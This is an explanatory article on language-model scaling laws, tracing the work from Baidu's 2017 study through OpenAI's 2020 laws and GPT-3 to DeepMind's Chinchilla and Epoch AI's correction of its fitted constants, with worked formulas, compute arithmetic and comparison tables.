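# Compute-optimal scaling laws: how a study of AI training became a plan for building larger models

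## What does a scaling law say about training an AI model?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers find the formula by training many models of different sizes, measuring how well each one performs and fitting a curve to the results. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews more than 50 scaling-law studies and finds that language generation is their most common subject and that model size and data are their most common variables.

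OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in 2020, and DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, revised them in 2022. Both groups were studying how training behaves, but developers used the results as a guide to what to build next and how much to spend on it.

### Predicting text

Language models learn by predicting text. Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model computes a probability for each possible continuation. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Three English words come to about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Researchers write D for the number of tokens a model trains on.

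Training on this task, which developers call pretraining, repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, by a method called gradient descent, so that the token that actually comes next would have received a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers, which is why course slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and their count, N, measures its size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

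Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn a lot from predicting the next word. From "The square root of 4 is 2" it can learn some arithmetic, and from a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* it can learn a fact about Virginia Woolf. This is why researchers are interested in a single number for how well a model predicts.

That number is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For one token the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1. For the model above, the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if "all" follows "thanks for", and 2.53 if "that" follows. The loss is the average of these penalties over a long stretch of text, and its unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the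 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means that on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and on how the software splits text into tokens. For the same reason, the losses of two models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

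No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Several words could follow "thanks for", for example, and even someone with perfect knowledge of English could not be sure which comes next. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss, which estimates the randomness of the text itself, remains however large the model and its data become. The reducible loss is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is the only part that scale can lower. Henighan and colleagues could estimate the irreducible loss for small images but not for language, even with results from the largest models of the day.

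### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. For a standard language model, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes for each parameter and each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which is 2 operations. The training program then runs the backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if the numbers inside the model changed. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that this takes two calculations of 2 operations each. One gives the effect of the parameter on the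 loss, which the program needs to adjust the parameter. The other gives the effect of the incoming number, which the program needs to continue the calculation back through earlier layers of the network. These 4 operations bring the total to 6.

In *Scaling*, a university lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) apply the rule to Llama, a Meta model with 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 5.48 × 10²³ operations. An Nvidia A100 chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 380,000 hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at $4 an hour. The real run took about 1,022,000 chip-hours, or about $4 million, partly because chips working together spend time exchanging data or standing idle, and the rule covers only arithmetic.

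The rule gives a good estimate of the amount of arithmetic. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), compared it with a fuller tally for six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. The rule is less accurate when a model reads very long passages, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the length. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that this work exceeds the rest only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens in a large model. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N has to be the number of parameters in use.

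If C is fixed, so is the product of N and D, so a larger model must be trained on less data. Farhadi and Pratt note that training a model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 60 billion parameters on half a trillion. This arithmetic alone doesn't determine which model is better.

### Why the curves look straight

Henighan and colleagues write their scaling law as

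L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x stands for N, D or C, L∞ is the irreducible loss, x₀ is a fitted constant and α is the exponent. The last term is a power law. Its defining property is that multiplying x by a given factor always shrinks the reducible loss in the same proportion, wherever one starts. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the reducible loss, and this holds for a small experiment as much as for the largest run in the world, so long as the law itself holds.

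This property makes the graph of L − L∞ against x a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by ten. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = α log x₀ − α log x, the equation of a line with slope −α. A straight line is easy to extend, and a run that has gone wrong shows up as a point above it.

The line can mislead readers about how much compute an improvement takes. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. If halving the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by k, then k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. (Kaplan and colleagues fitted no irreducible term, so in their formula the whole loss halves.) If the irreducible loss were 1.5 nats and the reducible loss 2, a million-fold increase in compute would reduce the total from 3.5 nats to 2.5, and the perplexity from about 33 to about 12. Halving the reducible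 loss again would take another million-fold increase. The factor depends heavily on the exponent. It would be 1,024 with an exponent of 0.1, and 4 with an exponent of 0.5.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that the graphs in OpenAI's paper make severe diminishing returns look like steady progress, because their axes are logarithmic and cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner. The essay estimates that compute grew about 70 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70 times again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A million-fold increase is a little more than three such steps.

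The arithmetic is right, but it only describes loss, and people buy a model for what it can do. Forethought grants that developers had room to increase their spending thousands of times over, and that a model's value may rise much faster than its score. Henighan and colleagues found something similar when they adapted their image models to classify pictures. Accuracy kept improving with model size even where the original loss had almost flattened out. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example to show that technical gains need not bring proportional economic gains.

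### Description, forecast, instruction

A law that includes both model size and data, written L(N, D), gives a loss for every combination of the two. People can read the fitted function in three ways.

A scaling law is first a description of finished training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula with five constants to the models' losses. As a description, the formula summarizes those results and can be checked against them, but it doesn't predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained.

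A scaling law becomes a forecast when someone puts in values of N and D larger than those of any finished run and assumes that the curve continues. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that scaling laws matter because they have held over so many orders of magnitude that researchers can extrapolate past the current frontier, in a field where theory seldom predicts anything in advance. That record is good evidence for a short extrapolation but weaker evidence for a long one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the laws empirical regularities and warns that they may fail at levels of compute or data beyond those observed so far. A power law with no floor must eventually fail, because it would predict a loss lower than the randomness of the text allows, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their curves must flatten at some point.

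The best model size for a given amount of compute can be calculated from the scaling law with some algebra and no new experiment. With compute fixed at C, the problem is to find the model size N and amount of data D that give the lowest loss L. Since 6ND = C, choosing N also determines D, so the loss depends only on model size. Loss is higher when the model is too small to use all its data, or so large that it sees too little data to use its capacity. The loss is lowest at a size in between, and researchers call a model of that size compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues state this minimisation problem in the first numbered equation of their paper, before any results.

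Turning a scaling law's forecast into an instruction for training a model requires a goal, which measurement cannot supply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the usual compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use its model may care more about the cost of running it, and will then want a smaller model than the formula gives. In practice, the gap between forecast and instruction is narrow, because most developers already have a budget and want a better model.

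Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law and used it to plan a model in the same paper. They predicted that the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's model of 280 billion parameters, would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size with about four times the data. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. They wanted the law because a developer usually knows the compute budget in advance and can afford to train a very large model only once, and so has to rely on a forecast instead of trial and error.

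The central question about scaling laws is how easily a description of training can be turned into a forecast, and the forecast into instructions. If each step takes only an assumption and a few lines of algebra, then researchers who publish a careful description of training have also published most of a plan for building a larger model.

### An early case at Baidu

All three readings appear in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which came out more than two years before OpenAI's paper. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese search company Baidu, took standard training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition and cut each into portions, starting with a tiny fraction of the data and roughly doubling it each time. For each portion they searched for the model that made the fewest errors on separate test data. The experiments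 used about 50 years of processor time, spread over many chips.

In every domain the error fell as a power law of the amount of data, though far more slowly than theory had led them to expect. Earlier theoretical work mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that four times or twice the data halves the error. The measured exponents, with the increase in data that each implies for a halving, were these:

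| Domain | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Share of images misclassified | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language, by character | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Language, by word | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |

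Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues argued that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", while more data and computation bring improvements a company can predict. They suggested using the curves to decide whether to enlarge a data set, project the computation needed for a target accuracy, and tell chip designers what their customers would want. They had already used the curves to catch faults. When their language models strayed from the curve on larger portions of the data, they took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones.

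KDnuggets' *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a commentary published within six months of the study by Hestness and colleagues, remarked that the findings "could even impact company strategies in some cases". But Hestness and colleagues had varied the amount of data and let that determine the size of the model. They gave no rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between the two, and OpenAI's researchers took up that problem in 2020.

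## What did OpenAI's 2020 study find, and what did it tell builders to do?

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. The text came from 20.3 million web documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. Nearly all the models were transformers, the design OpenAI had already used for GPT-2. The researchers varied the models' size and shape, the amount of data and the length of training, and recorded the loss on text the models had not seen.

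"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left embeddings, the numbers that represent each item in the vocabulary and each position in a passage, out of its parameter counts. Models with few layers seemed to follow a different curve from models with many when embeddings were included, but almost all the models fell on one line when they were left out.

### Three laws and a finding about shape

Loss follows a simple power law in model size, data or compute only when the other two are plentiful, so the study has a separate law for each. The percentages below are calculated from the exponents in these laws.

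| Quantity in short supply | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens (D) | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute (C), divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

To find the law for N, the researchers trained models on the full data set until the loss had almost stopped falling. For D, they trained one model design on smaller and smaller portions of the text and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped improving. For C, they found the model size that reached the lowest loss at each level of compute, and corrected for inefficient batch sizes (a batch is the text a model processes before each update of its parameters). The evidence was weakest for data, where the trend held over only a little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with six for model size and eight for compute.

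One formula joins the laws for N and D:

L(N, D) = [(N꜀ / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D꜀ / D]^α_D

Here N꜀ and D꜀ are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents in the table. The formula reduces to the law for N when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for D when the model is unlimited. If one quantity grows while the other stays fixed, the loss levels off. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid this leveling off. They noted that Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had instead found that the need for data grows faster than the model.

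For a given number of parameters, a transformer can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones, and the choice made very little difference to its loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 very wide layers to one shaped like GPT-2, with 48 layers less than half as wide, and their losses were within 3 percent. This finding gets less attention than the exponents, but planning depends on it. If the best shape changed unpredictably with size, a curve fitted to small models would predict large ones poorly, and developers would have to search for a good design at full scale, where each attempt is very expensive.

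### How to divide a budget

The law for D concerns a model that goes over the same limited text until it starts to memorise it. A developer with a fixed budget and plenty of text has a different problem, which is how large a model to build and how long to train it. For this Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula:

L(N, S) = (N꜀ / N)^0.077 + (S꜀ / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates to the parameters, and S꜀ is another fitted constant. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach after unlimited training. The second is the extra loss from stopping after S updates. Compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the number of tokens in a batch, so with a fixed compute budget a larger model gets fewer updates.

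Substituting C / 6NB for S and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise. The second term is then 0.077 / 0.76, or about a tenth, of the first. A developer should therefore stop training while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level where it would settle. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was much closer to that level, and Kaplan and colleagues took 2 percent as typical. They estimated that stopping at 10 percent instead would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute.

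The two terms must stay in this proportion as the budget grows, so they have to shrink by the same fraction. Reducing the first term by a tenth takes nearly four times as many parameters, while reducing the second by a tenth takes only about 15 percent more updates, because its exponent is ten times larger. The best batch size also grows as the loss falls, so each update uses more text, but most of any new compute still goes into making the model larger. In direct measurements, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27.

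For ten times the compute, this means training a model 10^0.73 = 5.4 times as large on 10^0.27 = 1.9 times as many tokens. A developer who had trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would next train one of 5.4 billion parameters on about 37 billion tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the model would be 29 times as large and the dataset only 3.5 times as large.

This advice favors size even though the exponent for data is larger, which *Agentic Large Language Models* observes looks at first like a contradiction. The advice favors size because a larger model learns more from each token, and so reaches a given loss with less text and fewer updates. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the largest models needed almost a hundred times less text than the smallest to reach the same loss.

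The rule left developers some latitude in choosing a model's size. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model takes less compute to run once trained.

### Where the paper turns to advice

The first four sentences of the paper's abstract describe the experiments. The last two explain that the relationships found in them show how best to divide a fixed computing budget, which is to train very large models on a modest amount of data and stop early.

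Much of the paper mixes description with advice in this way. It reports that loss falls as a power law, that a model's shape has little effect, and that large models need less text, all of which another laboratory could check. The statement that very large models are the best use of a fixed compute budget can also be checked, but it assumes a builder's goal. Elsewhere the researchers advised builders directly, writing that as the budget grows "it should be spent primarily on larger models". They also called for more work on splitting a model across many chips and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

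The researchers acknowledged limits to their evidence. In an appendix, they admitted that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They doubted their own forecasts of the best batch size at losses far below those they had measured. They also had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each update) for runs that stopped early, though they recommended stopping early.

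Kaplan and colleagues also found a conflict between their own laws. Under their allocation rule, training data grows with compute as C^0.27, but it would have to grow at about C^0.54 to keep the model from memorising its text. At a large enough budget, the loss predicted by the compute law therefore falls below the minimum set by the data law. They estimated that the two predictions would cross at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away.

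The study's two rules for how much data to use have confused later readers. In their survey, Sengupta and colleagues present the rule for avoiding memorisation alongside DeepMind's 2022 compute-optimal rule, as if both served the same purpose. For a model eight times as large, the OpenAI study's rule for avoiding memorisation requires about five times as much data, while its rule for a fixed computing budget requires only about twice as much.

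### What the authors said they were doing

The paper gives scientific reasons for the research and does not mention safety. The researchers compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and hoped someone would find the underlying theory. They also thought their results went beyond observation and provided "a predictive framework".

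Kaplan came to the work from theoretical physics. An interview in the Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023) presents him as drawn to AI by basic questions about the universe, intelligence and the mind. But in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, he said he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

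Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, founded the AI developer Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2023). Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown also co-founded it, so four of the 2020 study's ten authors started a company that builds large models and presents safety as its purpose.

They gave safety a much larger part in their later accounts. In the founders' conversation, one of them recalled that the scaling research belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought forecasting trends in AI would make other people take AI and the problem of safety seriously. Amodei agreed, and also said that "the whole reason" for making the models larger was that the existing ones were not clever enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

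Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that members of the company's future founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". A footnote adds that the laws justified the expense, but that the team also wanted AI systems that could read and write because they would make it easier to experiment with human values.

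These recollections date from years later and come from people whose company depends on the idea that safety research needs large models, which is a reason for some caution about motives. They are still compatible with the paper, since a group can want both to understand training and to have better models to study. If the recollections are accurate, at least some of the researchers already wanted larger models when they did the 2020 study, so it was not a neutral description that builders later put to an unexpected use.

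Amodei's own confidence in scaling seems to have come from seeing what a model could do rather than from a curve. In *Improving AI* (2023), an interview for the investment firm a16z, he said the moment for him was GPT-2 in 2019. Given five English sentences with French translations and then a sixth sentence in English, the model translated it.

### GPT-3

The first large application of the scaling study was GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, in May 2020. All ten of the study's authors also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It describes eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, was ten times the size of the largest earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token.

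Brown and colleagues drew on the scaling study in their paper's opening argument. Loss falls smoothly with scale, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, so they thought it plausible that a much larger model would also be much better at learning a task from a few examples in its instructions. They also credited the study for their decision to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their model of about 3 billion parameters, for example, was almost ten times the size of RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, but took roughly the same compute to train. Because the study had found that a model's shape made little difference, they could choose the number and width of layers to suit their chips. They also followed the earlier finding that larger models can use larger batches, and raised the batch size from half a million tokens for the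 smallest model to 3.2 million for the largest.

OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, although the allocation rule would give a small model far less text than a large one. Using equal data let OpenAI test whether loss falls smoothly with size when data is plentiful. The largest model was also smaller than the rule called for and trained on more text. Its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and for that budget the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted gives a best size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size.

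Brown and colleagues then checked the forecast by plotting loss against compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones, and comparing the result with the power law from the earlier study. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. This was a meaningful test because GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier study, which had 1.5 billion.

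However, it tested only the forecast, not the advice. A smooth curve shows that loss keeps falling as the budget grows and is divided in a certain way, but not whether a different division of the same budget would have done better. Finding that out required using a similar budget to train a smaller model on more text, which nobody did until DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

The lower loss brought better performance on many tasks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and other researchers had cited slow progress on it as a sign that expanding hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without any examples and 86 percent with a few, against a previous record of 68 percent. It still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown (2020) gave his first public talk on GPT-3 that August, in which he outlined the scaling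 laws behind its improvement and called for responsible use of such models.

### Larger models, about the same data

Other developers soon built models of the same size or larger. The parameter and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study, and the compute figures are estimates from the rule C ≈ 6ND.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (operations) |
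|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The largest of these models tripled in size between GPT-3 in 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG in late 2021, while the amount of training text fell slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues linked this pattern to the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and to GPT-3's example.

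Developers may have followed the example of GPT-3 more than the study's formula. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3. If its developers had started from GPT-3 and applied the exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens, they would have trained a model of about 365 billion parameters on about 390 billion tokens. By the same calculation, Gopher, which used 1.6 times the compute of GPT-3, would have had about 250 billion parameters and been trained on about 340 billion tokens. Both models were in fact larger and trained on less text. Developers seem to have simplified the 2020 study's rule, keeping the data at around 300 billion tokens and using any extra compute to make models larger.

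Megatron-Turing NLG also used almost exactly the amount of compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws for compute and data to contradict each other. They had thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but developers reached it in less than two years.

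## What did DeepMind's 2022 study correct?

Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study that loss falls predictably with scale, and that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should stop training well before the model stops improving. They disagreed about how to divide the compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2.

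The choice of rule matters little for small compute budgets but much more for large ones. With 10²¹ operations, enough for a modest experiment, the 2020 rule gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters and DeepMind's gives one of 2.86 billion, a difference of a factor of 1.6. Gopher, a flagship model, used 576 times as much compute. Extending both figures to that budget, with an exponent of 0.73 for the 2020 rule and 0.50 for DeepMind's, gives about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters, a difference of a factor of seven.

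### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and their largest model was about ten times the size of the largest in OpenAI's 2020 study. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

For the first estimate, the researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They plotted each run's loss against the compute it had used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and how many tokens it had processed by then. They then fitted power laws to the results.

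The second estimate used IsoFLOP profiles, which plot final loss against model size for a fixed compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues set nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving larger models fewer tokens so that every run within a budget used the same compute. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best model size. They then fitted a power law through the nine best sizes.

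For the third they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best division from it.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | just over 60 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| OpenAI's 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 480 billion |

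The IsoFLOP method gave similar exponents on two other collections of text, 0.50 for parameters on web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

Hoffmann and colleagues also published a table that developers could use directly. It lists the compute and number of training tokens for which each model size, from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, would be the best choice. A model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as OpenAI used. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and about 220 times Gopher's compute. The researchers warned that such long extrapolations are very uncertain, but they were confident that the large models of the day were too big for their compute budgets.

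In most rows of this table, the number of tokens is 20 to 22 times the number of parameters. This ratio is the source of the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* still teaches.

### The formula and its lowest point

The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with published constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is an estimate of the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited amount of text.

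To find the best division of a budget C, replace D with C / 6N:

L(N) = E + A / N^α + B (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Taking the derivative and multiplying through by N gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The left side is proportional to how much the loss falls with 1 percent more parameters, and the right side to how much it falls with 1 percent more tokens. On a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. If one side were larger, a developer could lower the loss by moving compute toward it, so the two sides are equal at the best split of compute.

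Replacing D with C / 6N once more and solving for N gives the rule:

N = G (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1 / G) (C / 6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

How fast the model and the data should grow depends only on α and β. If they are equal, both exponents are 0.5 and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. The published values give exponents of 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens, so the best ratio rises slowly as the budget grows.

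### What the published constants would have cost

DeepMind put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, a little above the 5.0 × 10²³ that the 6ND rule gives. With DeepMind's figure, C / 6 is 9.6 × 10²² and G is 1.34, so the formula gives a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3.0 trillion tokens. That model is less than half the size of Chinchilla and is trained on about twice as much text, or 93 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

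The discrepancy came from errors in the fit. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's color, then fitted the same formula again. The last three columns below show the best division of Gopher's budget for each set of constants.

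| Constants | E | A | B | α | β | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

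One error was rounding β to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise constants, including a β of 0.2849, in comments that DeepMind's researchers had left in the paper's source files. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to the power β, even this small change makes the third term about 13 percent too large for 100 billion tokens.

The other mistake was in the fitting program, which searches for the constants that minimize the formula's errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake. Because of it, the paper reported an implausibly narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably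 done fewer than 500.

If the refit is right, a builder who followed the published formula at Gopher's compute budget would have ended with a loss only about 0.007 nats above the best possible. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a run with a better split between model size and data could have reached the same loss with about 80 percent of the compute. The other 20 percent, about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, is more than a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The builder would also have needed about 1.6 trillion more tokens of text, though the smaller model would have taken less compute to run after training.

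The error grows with the compute budget because the two sets of constants have different exponents. At 10²⁶ operations, the published formula gives an optimum of 330 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, while the refit gives about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. If the refit is right, following the published formula at that budget would waste about 35 percent of the compute.

The refit's estimates are also uncertain. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate, and for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the reconstructed data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The main evidence for the refit is its agreement with DeepMind's first two methods, which did not depend on the faulty fit.

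### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's three methods estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. They said they chose the upper end because of the text they had and for computational efficiency. This choice avoided the error in their formula.

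The main comparison used MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25 percent. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, Gopher 60.0 percent and GPT-3 43.9 percent. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in 2 and worse in 4, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

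In 2021, the average prediction of 73 competitive forecasters was that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. DeepMind passed the 2023 figure in March 2022, with no more compute than it had used for Gopher.

Chinchilla also had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the test passages in its training data.

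The two models differed in more than size and data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind used a newer version of the training algorithm, stored the parameters more precisely during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the new algorithm and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss on their own, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from them. In a smaller experiment that kept these things equal, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters and one of 2.80 billion, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. These sizes are close to those the two rules give for 10²¹ operations. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

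That experiment and the Chinchilla run supply the comparison that was missing after GPT-3. By a rough estimate from the refit's constants, a run that split its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable training runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They also found that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute than their rule predicted, and concluded that even this rule might recommend models that are too large.

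### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the 2020 study's advice to grow models faster than data came partly from how it handled the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments at each update. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until the run ends. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models, designed for runs of about 130 billion tokens, and estimated the losses of shorter runs from measurements taken partway through. At those points the learning rate was still high, so the losses were worse than a run planned for that length would have reached. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look less effective than it is.

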